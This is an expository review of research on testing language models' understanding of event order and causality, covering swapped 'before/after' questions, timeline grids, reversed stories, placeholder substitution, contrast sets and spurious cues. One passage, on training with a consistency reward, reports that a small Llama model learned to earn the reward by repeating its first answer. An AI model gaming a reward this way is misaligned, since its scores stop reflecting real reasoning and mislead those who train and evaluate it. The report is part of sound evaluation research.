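The sentence *The committee dismissed the director after the auditor exposed the fraud* mentions the later event first. A model that assumes events happened in the order they are mentioned will put the dismissal before the exposure, and may then take the dismissal for the cause. TORQUE catches some of these errors with questions about what happened before and after the same event. Other tests check whether a model's answers about time are consistent with one another, present the same story in forward and reverse order, or replace words that could reveal a cause.

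### Swapping "before" and "after"

In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether models contradict themselves about the order of events. They took 224 yes-or-no questions about which of two events came first and wrote a second version of each with "before" and "after" swapped. If the Obama administration joined the West before June 12, for example, it did not join after June 12, so the two versions should get opposite answers. A model got credit only if it answered both versions correctly, and it counted as contradicting itself if it gave the same answer to both.

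These are the results, in percent, when the prompt included worked examples:

| Model | Both answers right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 27.2 |
| LLaMA-2-chat 70B | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 33.9 | 62.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 32.0 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 11.9 | 85.1 |

The paper highlights that models contradict themselves in at least 27% of predictions, and that figure is GPT-4's best result. Without worked examples, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 31% of pairs.

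Random guessing would give contradictory answers to the two versions of a question half the time. Models that contradicted themselves far more often were probably favouring "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. LLaMA-2 7B, when given no examples, gave the same answer to both versions of almost every question. This bias hides any ability the model has to work out the order of events. By contrast, when GPT-4's two answers were consistent, they gave the correct order about 93% of the time.

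The test may also count some correct answers as contradictions. Qiu and colleagues reversed the right answer whenever they swapped the words, but if two events happened at the same time, "no" is correct for both versions.

Later work found related problems in newer models. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that models answer "before" more often than "after". *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) found that, in several languages, models often give different answers when a question refers to the same time by an event instead of by a date such as January 1994.

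### Reconstructing a whole timeline

A model can order two events correctly and still fail to follow a longer story. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 stories, each with 8 to 78 events and very few dates. For every pair of events, a model had to choose one of the thirteen relations in Allen's interval algebra, such as "before", "overlaps" or "during". Together, these relations cover every way two stretches of time can be arranged.

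The models wrote their answers in a grid that covered each pair of events twice, once in each direction. If one cell has the interview before the job offer, the mirrored cell should have the job offer after the interview. The table shows how often, in percent, the two cells disagreed and how often the models matched the researchers' labels. The last column is the score on the same pairs of a program that always answers "before".

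| Model | Contradictory pairs | Correct, where answered | Always "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3 | 56.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6 | 58.5 | 62.4 |

A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable output. None of the five is among the strongest models of December 2026.

Qiu and colleagues asked their two questions separately, whereas here a model fills in both cells in one answer and can work out the second from the first. DeepSeek's 0.3% therefore doesn't mean that self-contradiction has disappeared since GPT-4's 27%.

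DeepSeek was also wrong about a quarter of the pairs it answered, even though it hardly ever contradicted itself. Sakhawat and colleagues used a solver to look for the contradiction-free timeline closest to each model's answers. On the pairs a model had answered, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for DeepSeek and at most 2.5 points for any of the four models. The solver raised scores on the full grid by 6 to 14 points, but mainly by filling in blanks, and writing "before" in every blank worked better.

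The four models gave usable answers for only 35% to 60% of pairs, mostly because the scoring program discarded grid rows that had one or two symbols too many or too few. A less strict program raised DeepSeek's share of usable answers from 60% to 84%. Low scores on the full grid therefore partly reflect errors in counting columns.

The models had most trouble with flashbacks. In one story, the reader learns late that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", before an interview that the story has already described. On pairs where one event came before the other, a model could be misled by the order in the story and by the order of the list of events in the prompt. DeepSeek scored 91% to 92% when at least one of these orders matched the true order. When neither did, DeepSeek fell to 74% and GPT-6-Luna to 71%. Both still got most flashbacks right, so they weren't simply following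 the order of mention.

Gemini's accuracy fell to 38% or lower whenever the list was in the wrong order, however the story told the events. It apparently relied on positions in the list, which give no information about the events. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found a milder effect of order in models that read text alongside a series of pictures. These models did better on statements with "before" or "then", where the text follows the order of the pictures, than on statements with "after" or "earlier".

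Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models' errors come mostly from misreading individual relations, and rarely from failing to combine relations they have read correctly. Only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart occurred when it had the two facts needed to work out the answer. But the researchers counted blank answers as errors, and discarding a row removes those facts as well as the answer, so the true share may be higher.

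The labels contradict each other in 32 of the stories, although leaving those stories out didn't change the ranking of the models. There is also no human score, so we can't tell how far 75% is from what a careful reader would achieve.

### Telling a story backwards

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of narrative order by writing stories in which they already knew which events caused which.

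1. A language model generates a large pool of events, such as an art exhibition, a wine tasting and a charity fundraiser.
2. The researchers link a few of them into a chain in which each event causes the next.
3. The language model writes a story that states every link, either in causal order or in reverse.
4. The model under test receives only the story and answers ten questions about whether one event caused another.

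The reversed story about the exhibition starts with the fundraiser, which the wine tasting made possible, and then goes back to the wine tasting, which resulted from the exhibition. These links are explicit in the text, so a reader needs no outside knowledge. To check the roughly 2,500 stories, team members who hadn't seen the chains tried to reconstruct 100 of them from the text and succeeded with 98.

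In the main results, GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order but worse on reversed ones, and the longer the chain, the worse it did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding worked examples made little difference. Yamin and colleagues found the same pattern in stories based on CauseNet, a database of causal claims taken from Wikipedia and other websites.

Reversing the order in which a story's events are mentioned does not change its meaning, since both versions state the same causes. The lower scores on reversed stories are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o partly relied on the order of mention and took the event mentioned first for the cause.

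The effect of length also has a simpler explanation. A chain of 12 events has 66 pairs, only 11 of which are neighbours, so most questions about such a story require the model to connect facts from several sentences. This gives it more chances to make a mistake or use a shortcut.

### Why a causal graph helps

The researchers also had GPT-4o write out the whole chain of causes as a causal graph, then took the answers from the graph without asking the model anything further. On reversed stories, this raised accuracy to the level for stories told in causal order. GPT-4o could therefore extract the right causes from a reversed story, even though it often got questions about them wrong.

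But the gain disappeared when Yamin and colleagues gave the graph back to GPT-4o together with the story and asked the questions again. They suggest that a model has to work through the whole story to build the graph, but can use the shortcut again when it sees the story a second time.

That is plausible, but the two conditions also differ in whether the model has to answer a causal question. When the answers come straight from the graph, it does not. If the graph shows the exhibition causing the wine tasting and the wine tasting causing the fundraiser, the scoring method automatically counts the exhibition as a cause of the fundraiser. A model answering the question has to make that connection itself. The missing comparison is to give the model its graph without the story. Good answers would mean the story had been distracting it, while poor answers would mean it had trouble using the graph.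 The human-made event graphs that Kadam and Ferraro added to prompts also helped some models and not others.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

In one story, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful and so improves her thinking. The model is then asked whether the job led to increased happiness. It should answer "yes" if it follows the story and "no" if it relies on what usually happens. Yamin and colleagues told these stories in causal order, so that narrative order couldn't also mislead the model.

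A similar test used causal links from CauseNet. To find links that conflicted with its prior knowledge, the model was first asked whether each one would be unusual, and it labeled about 5% that way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 100 stories that contained such links and 100 that didn't.

| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer taken from graph |
|---|---|---|---|
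| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Here the model goes wrong by giving too little weight to the passage. A program that only matched words would have no prior assumptions about stress and happiness to use instead.

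The figures for sentences from the web are less reliable, because the researchers joined sentences that originally described different things. In one story, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are then the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. That age range includes young children, so the second sentence must be about accidents in general. A careful reader might not link causes across such sentences, but the graph method always does, and the scoring counts that as correct. The model-written stories are more coherent, so the 33-point gap there is better evidence that GPT-4o relied on prior knowledge over the text.

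Stories in which one event had several effects, or several events had one effect, were only slightly harder than simple chains.

### Replacing names with placeholders

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tried to remove the influence of such beliefs altogether. Their main test uses CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that a program generates from causal models with known probabilities. The questions fall into three groups:

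- Observational questions concern how often *Y* occurs among cases where *X* has a certain value, P(*Y* | *X* = *x*).
- Interventional questions concern what happens to *Y* if someone sets *X* to that value, P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)).
- Counterfactual questions concern what *Y* would have been in a case where *X* actually had a different value.

In one interventional question, an alarm rings with probability 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The question is whether drinking coffee increases the chance that the alarm rings. Based on the numbers, the answer is "yes". Caliper replaces the variable names with placeholders such as X₁ but keeps the numbers. A model that works from the numbers and the causal structure should give the same answer, while one that relies on beliefs about coffee and alarms may not.

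Yu and Zhou tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. These are their average scores:

| Questions | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Interventional | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 |

The researchers argue that if placeholders simply made the text harder to read, scores on observational questions would have fallen too. But the models scored 50.8% on those questions with the original names, which is about chance, so their scores had almost no room to fall. A second check, on CLadder questions that already use made-up words, has the same problem. Placeholders made no difference there, but the models either scored close to chance or gave nearly every question the same answer.

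Placeholders lowered interventional scores by 21 points on questions about vaccines but raised them by 9 points on questions about water. This suggests that the models relied on prior knowledge of vaccines, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

The paper's own examples contain mistakes, although the replacement should preserve CLadder's causal structure. One question is about whether taking assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. The altered version gives probabilities for X₃, which replaces "freckles", but the question is about the chance of X₂, which replaces "treatment", so it is no longer the same question. In the coffee example, "drink" stays in the text while "drinking" becomes X₂. Yu and Zhou printed the cases in which a model lost the most confidence, so these may be unusually bad. Still, some of the 7.6-point drop on interventional questions may come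 from such mistakes.

Nine larger open models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters, had to answer immediately and lost 6.7 points on average. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, also found no sign that GPT-4o depended on familiar names when it reasoned step by step. It scored 70.0% with ordinary events, 71.2% with implausible ones and 72.4% with made-up words across all three kinds of CLadder question. These sets contain different questions, so the comparison isn't as close as Caliper's. But the scores are well above chance, so they could have fallen noticeably if the model depended on names. The drop that Caliper found may occur largely in models that answer without reasoning.

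### When the nouns carry the knowledge

Caliper's largest drops are on two other benchmarks. CRASS has multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE tests whether a model can pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Neither comes with a causal model, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. The nine larger models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

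Yu and Zhou take this as further evidence that models show little structural causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. That conclusion doesn't follow for these two benchmarks, because even a perfectly sound reasoner would lose accuracy on them. An invented question in the style of CRASS is "A man dropped a glass on the floor. What would have happened if he had dropped a pillow?" With placeholders, it becomes "An X₁ dropped an X₂ on the X₃. What would have happened if he had dropped an X₄?" Nobody can tell whether an X₄ would break. CLadder questions include the numbers needed for the answer, but this one requires knowledge of glasses and pillows, and only the nouns show that this knowledge is relevant.

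Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed nouns, in their case from natural language inference (NLI) items. They concluded that a model that still did well was probably using shortcuts, whereas Yu and Zhou conclude that a model that does badly depends on surface words. Which interpretation is right depends on whether the remaining text still determines the answer. On CLadder it should, so a drop in accuracy is a bad sign. On CRASS it often doesn't, so we should expect a drop, and it is unclear why models still get 62% right when guessing among four options would give 25%.

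Models were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when a question had more nouns to replace, which both explanations predict. A better test would put the necessary facts in the passage before replacing the nouns, for example that X₂s break when they fall and X₄s don't. It would also help to know how people score on the altered questions, which the study doesn't report.

High scores on the original CRASS questions aren't strong evidence of causal reasoning. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out in their survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, that each question typically changes just one fact. Real cases often involve long texts and several interacting events.

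### Related facts and explanations

Two statements can be true and about the same subject without one explaining the other. The cerebellum controls posture, and the medulla oblongata, another part of the brain, controls coughing, but the second fact doesn't explain the first. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) collected 3,008 pairs of statements from school materials for grades 9 to 12 and asked 21 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, whether the second statement in each pair causally explains the first.

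The table covers pairs in which both statements are true. It shows how often, in percent, some of the models answered "yes".

| Model | "Yes" when it explains | "Yes" when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 12 | 13 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 70 | 32 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 85 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 24 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93 | 64 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, larger models were better at recognising explanations, although the paper concludes that they only became more sensitive to relatedness. The smallest LLaMA model said "yes" equally often whether or not there was a real explanation, while the largest said "yes" 49 percentage points more often when there was one. Larger models also accepted more false explanations, but this increase was much smaller than the increase for true ones.

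Performance leveled off among the larger models. No model scored above 0.55 on these pairs by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. The study includes no human score and no models from the leading closed families, so it can't show that 0.55 is a general limit.

To see whether the models were relying on relatedness, Liu and colleagues used another model to measure how similar in meaning the two statements in each pair were. Among pairs with no real explanation, the ones that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for the ones it rejected. This is consistent with the model confusing relatedness with explanation, but the difference is less than half the typical spread within each group, so similarity alone would poorly predict which pairs the model accepts. Real explanations are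 also somewhat more similar to what they explain (about 0.586 on average, against 0.555 for the other pairs), so similarity is a weak but legitimate clue that an explanation is real.

Many of the items aren't about events. In one, the fact that two adjacent angles on a straight line add up to 180 degrees explains why one is 110 degrees if the other is 70. Most people would call that a reason rather than a cause. A model that applied the usual meaning of "causally" in the question could answer "no" and be marked wrong.

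According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, researchers have found that GPT models tend to infer causes where there are none, while Qwen models often don't infer a cause that the text supports. GPT models may make this error partly because writers often mark causes with phrases like "lead to" but rarely say that two events are unrelated.

### Same evidence, different question

A model might detect that a finding sounds favourable without identifying what it is evidence for. Kong and Li (2026) tested this in *Same Evidence, Different Target* using 49 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same evidence, but their questions are about different causal claims.

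One pair of prompts concerns a programme that some schools adopted and others didn't. To estimate its effect, researchers need the two groups to have followed similar trends beforehand. The evidence indicates that they did in sixth-grade mathematics. The first prompt's claim is about the programme's effect on sixth-grade mathematics, which the evidence supports, so the right label is "favors". The second prompt's claim is about ninth-grade mathematics, which the evidence doesn't address, so the right label is "wrong target". The other two options are "challenges" and "unresolved". Two reviewers who hadn't seen the intended labels both agreed with them on 94 of the 98 prompts.

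A model gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right, so a model that follows the tone of the evidence never gets credit. Qwen2.5-7B's highest-scoring option was right for both prompts in only 4 pairs, compared with about 3 expected from picking at random among four options.

Kong and Li then trained a simple classifier on 144 separate examples to predict the label from the model's internal activity just before it answers. On the test pairs, the classifier got 21 of 49 right with Qwen2.5-7B, 21 with Qwen3-8B and 18 with Llama-3.1-8B. It did as well on types of evidence that it hadn't seen in training. Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity therefore contained information about which question the evidence addressed, but its answers didn't reflect that information. Similarly, GPT-4o could extract a causal graph and then answer as if it hadn't.

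Part of the difference may arise because the classifier learned what "wrong target" means from 144 labeled examples, while the model had only a one-line definition. A classifier trained the same way but given only the model's scores for the four options got 8 pairs right, so training explains some of the gap but probably not all.

The pairs don't rule out word matching either. In the school example, the evidence and the first claim both mention sixth grade, but the second claim mentions ninth grade, so comparing those words is enough to spot the wrong target. Kong and Li tried classifiers based on the wording of the whole prompt, which got at most 4 pairs right. They didn't try any that directly compared the claim's words with the evidence's. Many of the other pairs are subtler, for example where the same variable has a different role in the analysis.

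### Can training or prompting help?

Gui and Ji use placeholders to teach models to reason, whereas Caliper uses them to test reasoning. GPT-4o-mini first replaces each event in a question, such as husbands setting an alarm, with a symbol. A program then turns the symbols into random letters so that the model can't learn to associate a letter with an answer. Gui and Ji fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the altered questions and their worked solutions. New questions go through the same replacement before the model answers them.

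The table shows accuracy after training on 100 examples, with GPT-4o for comparison. All three systems reason before answering. PrOntoQA tests logical deduction.

| Test and system | Ordinary events | Implausible events | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| CLadder, normal training | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| CLadder, placeholder training | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
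| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o | 86.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| PrOntoQA, normal training | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| PrOntoQA, placeholder training | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

Placeholder training improved every CLadder score. On PrOntoQA, it lowered scores by 12 points on ordinary events and raised them by 12 on implausible ones. We would expect this pattern if normal training had taught the model a shortcut that works only when events are plausible. When 90% of the data was used for training, placeholder training's advantage nearly disappeared on CLadder but grew to 19 points on PrOntoQA's implausible events.

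The method helps with reasoning about events after another model has found them. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and identifies the events, and both tests state their rules or probabilities outright. In a news story, most of the task is finding the events and working out how the text relates them.

Another approach makes a model check its own answers. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting* generates variants of a question about time, for instance by changing "before" to "after", and requires the answers to be consistent. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Think Thrice* that it notably reduced contradictions about the order of events. However, consistent answers can still be wrong, as DeepSeek's timelines showed.

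In double counterfactual consistency, Lin and colleagues' own method, a model answers a question, changes one fact in the question and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. In the example of the dismissed director, the model might swap the two roles and then swap them back. The first and third answers should match. If they don't, the model starts over, which took about four attempts on average.

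The researchers tested this on mathematics and programming problems, not on passages about events. For most models, it improved results on altered school mathematics problems, including those with irrelevant information added. Qwen models did worse on some of these until the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt. On altered programming problems, Llama models improved and the others got worse. On ordinary school mathematics, it gave little or no gain over worked examples alone.

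Lin and colleagues also used agreement between the first and third answers as a reward in training, which brought slightly larger gains on the altered mathematics problems. But a model can earn that reward by repeating its first answer, without reasoning about the change. A small Llama model learned to do this when the researchers deliberately let training run too long. They recommend stopping training early to prevent it.

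## What can an adversarial test prove about understanding?

An adversarial test is evidence about event understanding only to the extent that we can rule out other explanations for the model's answers. For example, a model can fail because the adversarial edit made the question invalid, or pass by using a better word-matching rule.

### When an answer counts as evidence

Suppose a researcher rewrites the example as *The committee and the director parted ways after the auditor exposed the fraud*, and a model no longer answers "the director" when asked who was dismissed. The model may still have understood the sentence, because the director may have resigned. A different answer is a mistake only if the text determines the right one, and ImperfectiveNLI's example of the storm and the gazebo arguably doesn't.

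People must also be able to find the right answer in the edited text. If their scores drop as much as the model's, the edit has probably just made the text harder to read.

The edit must also leave in place everything a sound reader needs, which Caliper's placeholders often failed to do on commonsense questions.

A right answer needs a different check. It supports the claim that a model understands an event only if a model without that understanding would probably have answered differently. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

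P(right answer | the model understands the event) / P(right answer | the model follows some other rule)

An adversarial test can rule out only the word-matching rules that fail it. On the original sentence, a reader and a matcher that picks the person nearest to "dismissed" are about equally likely to answer "the director", so that answer can't separate them. If the reader is right 95% of the time after the roles are swapped, and this matcher 5%, a right answer is 19 times as likely from the reader as from the matcher. But a matcher that takes the noun phrase after "dismissed" also gets the swapped sentence right, so the swap can't separate that matcher from the reader.

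### Crossing wording and event

Meaning-preserving changes correspond to what the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls invariance tests, and event-changing edits correspond to what it calls sensitivity tests. Applying neither, either one, or both to a sentence gives four versions. In the table, the question is always "Who was dismissed?", and every sentence ends with "after the auditor exposed the fraud".

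| Wording | Event | Sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The committee dismissed the director | The director |
| Changed | Kept | The director was dismissed by the committee | The director |
| Kept | Changed | The director dismissed the committee | The committee |
| Changed | Changed | The committee was dismissed by the director | The committee |

"Kept" wording means the same words in the same active construction, even if two nouns trade places. Here is how four imaginary systems would do:

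| Version | Nearest person to "dismissed" | Noun phrase after "dismissed" | Reacts to any edit | Sound reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| New wording, same event | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Same wording, new event | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| New wording, new event | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| All four right? | No | No | No | Yes |

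The system that reacts to any edit answers "the director" for the original and "the committee" for anything else, as a program might if it had memorised the original. It has the best average of the three flawed systems because two of the three edits change the event. It would get full marks on a test with only event-changing edits, and the nearest-person matcher would get full marks on a test with only rewordings.

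The last version catches a model that passes the other three by answering "the director" whenever the sentence contains "by" and otherwise giving the noun phrase after "dismissed".

Even four right answers don't rule out every shortcut. A program could look for "was dismissed" and take the noun phrase before it or, if that phrase is absent, take the noun phrase after "dismissed". This rule fits the verb's grammar, but it fails when the text says that the committee "dismissed the director's complaint" or "let the director go".

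### What an average hides

Joint scoring gives credit only when a model gets every version of a passage right, so it can separate models with the same average score. For example, three models could all average 50% on a test of 100 passages, each with an original version and one edit that changes the event. Under joint scoring, a word matcher that gets every original right and every edit wrong would score 0 out of 100. A model whose mistakes fall at random would score about 25, and a model that fully understands half of the passages and always fails on the rest would score 50.

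More generally, if a model gets a share *a* of the originals right and a share *b* of the edits, its joint score *J* must satisfy

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

and it equals *ab* if the mistakes are independent. A joint score well below *ab* suggests that the model tends to get one version right at the expense of the other, as a word matcher does. Comparing *J* with the average alone is unfair to the model, because joint scores fall as groups grow. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, completes 81% of pairs but only 66% of groups of four.

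Recent language models can still answer basic questions correctly but fail to answer reformulated versions consistently. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 both answered 98.9% of the basic logic questions correctly. When they had to answer a whole family of reformulated questions consistently, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 86.6%. Changing a sentence to the passive voice was the easiest reformulation for most models. High joint scores are possible, however. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of misogyny detection, also scores near-identical pairs together, and a strong language model with a suitable prompt reached the ceiling.

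### Contrast sets

TORQUE's groups of time questions are one example of joint scoring. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a general method. Experts, preferably the people who built a dataset, take items from its test set and manually make small edits that usually change the right answer. They don't look at any model's output, so the edits don't target one model's quirks. A model passes a *contrast set* only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right.

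The researchers applied the method to ten datasets, three of which involve events and time. In MATRES, a model must decide which of two events came first. MC-TACO contains questions about plausible durations, frequencies and similar properties of events, and answering them usually requires common sense. DROP includes questions about the order of events in wars.

| Dataset and model | Original items | Edited items | Complete sets |
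|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES, CogCompTime 2.0 (accuracy) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| MC-TACO, RoBERTa (exact match) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP, MTMSN (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

One MC-TACO passage describes Tom Ransome as a dissolute alcoholic, and "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited passage, Tom keeps very healthy habits. RoBERTa's score fell from 38% to 14% on edited passages like this one, which suggests that it often failed to take such changes into account.

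The low share of sets answered entirely correctly is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems. MATRES has 401 edits in 239 sets, so a typical set has two or three items, counting the original. If the model's mistakes were independent, its accuracy on the separate items would give about 35% of sets entirely correct, and it got 40.6%. For MC-TACO, the same calculation gives 5%, and the model got 8%. The joint scores therefore show no sign of the error pattern expected from word matching beyond what the separate scores already show, although difficult passages could be masking such a pattern because they make every version hard.

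Some MATRES edits correspond to the two directions of the four-version design. One sentence says that Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Moving the "once" clause to the front keeps the order of events the same, while replacing "once" with "before" reverses it. The model was right on 66.5% of edits to the order of mention and 60.0% of edits to conjunctions. With roughly 200 edits of one kind and 100 of the other, that gap could be due to chance.

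On DROP, the model did worst when the researchers reordered events, with an F1 of 47.3, compared with 67.5 when they added reasoning steps. But only 25 of the edits in this analysis were reorderings. Some changed the dates of events, which can reverse the right answer, while others changed the order in which the passage mentioned them, which shouldn't. A single score for both can't show whether the model kept answers it should have changed or changed answers it should have kept.

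To check whether the edits had simply made the questions harder, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four of the datasets, each person taking only items that others had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited versions, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. They did not do this for MATRES, MC-TACO or DROP, so the event results lack that check.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" says that contrast sets, which are made by slightly editing test examples, have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model doesn't follow the right rule on passages similar to the original, but a pass can't confirm that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit.

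### Which cues are spurious?

Whether a right answer came from a shortcut depends on which cues count as legitimate. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict position that no single word should carry information about the answer in a task meant to test understanding. That is, for every word *xᵢ*, the probability *p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) should be the same for every label *y*.

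Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It occurs more often in positive reviews, so a program that only has to sort reviews can sensibly use it. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a negative or sarcastic review, and wouldn't judge by that word alone. They think a dataset that rewards judging by single words doesn't test understanding.

Even a mild human preference breaks the rule. Suppose that a dataset has two labels, and its writers discard a share *r* of the examples in which a word appears with the label they don't associate with it. The other label's share of that word's examples then rises from a half to

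1 / (2 − *r*)

For *r* = 0.2, that is about 56%. Whether a statistical test notices depends on how many examples, *n*, contain the word:

*z* = (*p̂* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*)

where *p̂* is the observed share. With 100 examples, *z* is about 1.1, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 it is about 11. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the cue easier to detect without making it any weaker.

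Models pick up these weak cues. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on natural language inference (NLI) a single word instead of a pair of sentences. Words strongly associated with a label in the training data raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points more than weakly associated words did. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

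They also work out when edits can remove such cues. Under strong simplifying assumptions, edits should in practice change the right answer about half the time, whichever word is edited. When experts edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, 43% of edits to the median word changed the answer, and nearly all the associations between words and answers disappeared. Expert edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the associations stayed about as strong as before. The four versions of the dismissal sentence meet the strict standard, since "by" occurs once with each answer. Without the last version, "by" would occur only with the answer "the director".

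Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that some words predict a label for good reason. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with praise. If the writer had reviewed a movie instead, the verdict would usually stay the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it. Some reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one using "amazing" as an insult. So a model is likely to fail on new data if it relies on "pizza", but mostly not if it relies on "amazing".

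Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show how hard the strict rule is to satisfy. For no word to predict the verdict, reviewers would have to use "wasn't" exactly as often as "was", in both positive and negative reviews. Praise would be phrased as "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". They also couldn't praise one food more than another. Hardly any real text is like that. Even if it were, the verdict would still depend on both the verb and the adjective, so a word can matter even if it carries no information by itself. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify harmful cues from statistics alone, without knowing something about the task.

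In the running example, a model might answer "the director" because committees dismiss directors more often than the reverse. That cue, like "pizza", has no bearing on the correct answer. The word "after" is more like "amazing", because replacing it with "before" changes the order of events, and a model that ignored it would misread the text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) stresses that many cues are like "after". The label depends on them but also on other information, so a model should neither ignore them nor rely on them alone.

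The strict rule therefore helps in writing a test, because balancing the words removes easy ways to get the right answer. But it is a poor guide for judging a model, where it is better to ask Eisenstein's question of whether changing a given word would change the right answer.

### When easier passages don't help

In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) made questions easier, rather than harder as adversarial tests do. They trained five models, including a version of BiDAF, on the exam questions in RACE, then changed the test passages to give the answer away. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

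| Test passage | Range over five models, % correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 41.8–44.1 |
| Original plus a sentence stating the answer to the question | 42.1–44.9 |
| Original plus the answer at the end and a note at the start saying it is there | 42.0–45.1 |
| Only the sentence stating the answer | 46.1–55.6 |
| Only the answer | 49.5–66.0 |

Parikh and colleagues conclude that the models merely match patterns and overfit their training data. But the models were poor at matching words as well as at reading. The added sentence usually repeats most of the question right beside the correct option, so a competent word matcher should have done very well. On SQuAD, distractor sentences with a similar layout easily led BiDAF to a wrong answer.

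Adding hints to the question gave equally mixed results. Listing the three wrong options as "not" the answer lowered scores by 5 to 14 points, which would make sense if the models tended to pick any option the question named. But that tendency should also have raised scores when the question named the right option, and no score rose by even one point.

Unfamiliarity with explicit hints may explain more. Exam passages don't normally state their answers outright, so the models had no reason to learn to look for them. Training the models on passages with explicit hints taught them to use the hints but little else. They scored 95% to 99% on such passages and only 27% to 29% on ordinary ones.

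A passage edited to make the question easier is a useful control. If a model doesn't improve when a new sentence states the answer, it may be failing on a harder edit because the text is strange, rather than because the edit changed a particular event.

### Ability and its use

Some models contain information that their answers don't reflect. Kong and Li's classifier could often identify which claim a piece of evidence addressed from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity, but the model itself rarely answered correctly.

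When a model fails a test but researchers can recover the relevant information from its internal states, there are two possible explanations. One is that the model lacks the ability. The information may be a by-product of processing grammar or vocabulary that plays no part in how the model chooses an answer, and only the classifier that researchers trained to recover it links it to an answer. The other is that the model has the ability but doesn't apply it, perhaps because a bias toward "yes" or a learned assumption about the world is stronger.

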